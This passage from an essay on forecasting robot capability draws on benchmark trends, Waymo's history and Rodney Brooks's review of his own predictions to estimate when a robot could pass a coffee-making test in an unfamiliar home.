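Progress on software tasks is a poor guide to progress in robotics, because an AI can attempt software tasks thousands of times without breaking anything. But similar evidence now exists for robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks and counts the tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time. The share rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August 2026, and then to 43 percent in the next three months. Playground's overall measure of relative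 ability grew 2.4-fold in that year and more than ninefold in those three months. Precision tasks, where Astra had done badly, showed no measurable progress for a year, and then the best system's odds of success rose 21-fold.

A robot that succeeds 80 percent of the time has about an even chance of succeeding three times in a row. But a benchmark usually repeats a fixed set of tasks, and three unfamiliar kitchens would be harder. Playground also reports that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved and that the leading systems are slow and expensive.

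If the pace since September holds, Playground expects the top system to finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, in minutes and for about $12 each. That pace may well not continue. Much of the jump came when general-purpose language models entered the rankings, where they now hold the first two places, and a new kind of system can bring a one-time gain. But even at half the pace, forecasts from early 2026 would look cautious.

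### Forecasts that proved too fast

Self-driving cars are the standard warning against such extrapolation, and Holson himself cites them. Waymo, Google's self-driving car project, was driving on public roads in 2009, but he could not buy a ride until 2024. Most of those 15 years went into improving reliability, which the strict version of the coffee test also measures.

Rodney Brooks revisits his 2018 forecasts in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. Brooks is a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and he notes that the company has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. In 2018 he predicted when a robot would be able to get around just about any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow paths between furniture. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable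 one no earlier than 2035. In the summer of 2026 he wrote that nobody had given such a demonstration yet and that the two product dates were "in real danger".

Brooks calls much of what companies show "humanoid theater". He complains that the homes in the videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people living in them. That description fits the mock kitchens where many companies train and test, but not the three real homes that π0.5 had tidied more than a year earlier, or the 30 homes that Figure reported some weeks after he wrote. Neither result meets his standard, since π0.5 moves on wheels and tidying a bedroom does not require a robot to climb stairs. The coffee test does not require climbing stairs either if the home is on one floor, so a robot could pass it without meeting Brooks's standard.

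Brooks's way of forecasting also favours caution, because a "no earlier than" date is wrong only if the event comes early. If a robot first got around any home in 2060, all three of his dates would still be correct, but they would be useless as a guide. A Manifold trader who buys "yes" for 2029, by contrast, loses if the robot is one month late. His record is therefore better evidence that he has rarely been too pessimistic than that he has been accurate. He admits that some of his dates were too optimistic, including the one for robots that help elderly people get out of bed and wash, which he had put at no earlier than 2028 and now expects much later.

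Brooks also expects a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048, a forecast that recalls Wozniak's comparison of computers with pets. By his estimates, an expensive robot that can find its way to the kitchen in most American homes could come 18 years earlier.

Brooks's most useful warning for the coffee test is that a predicted achievement, when it arrives, is often weaker than the prediction's wording suggested. Waymo's taxis count as driverless, but remote workers can give them instructions, and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. Rivière and Denain cite robot food delivery as evidence that autonomous navigation is already a commercial product, but Brooks counts at least three people in every delivery: one who loads the food, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator who can step in.

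Both descriptions are accurate, because the robots mostly find their own way but the deliveries still depend on people. Coffee robots may well develop the same way, with an operator on call when a lid sticks or a machine does not start. That service would satisfy many customers but would not meet condition 5.

Making one documented cup depends mainly on software that can understand a new kitchen and on a team that keeps trying, and recent forecasts have underestimated progress in those respects. The strict version of the test, three flawless cups at the first try, depends on reliability, which forecasters have usually expected too soon. A 73 percent chance of a single success by the end of 2028 therefore seems reasonable, or even slightly low after the progress of late 2026. For the strict version, 2034 is plausible, but the date carries less weight because nobody knows who chose it.
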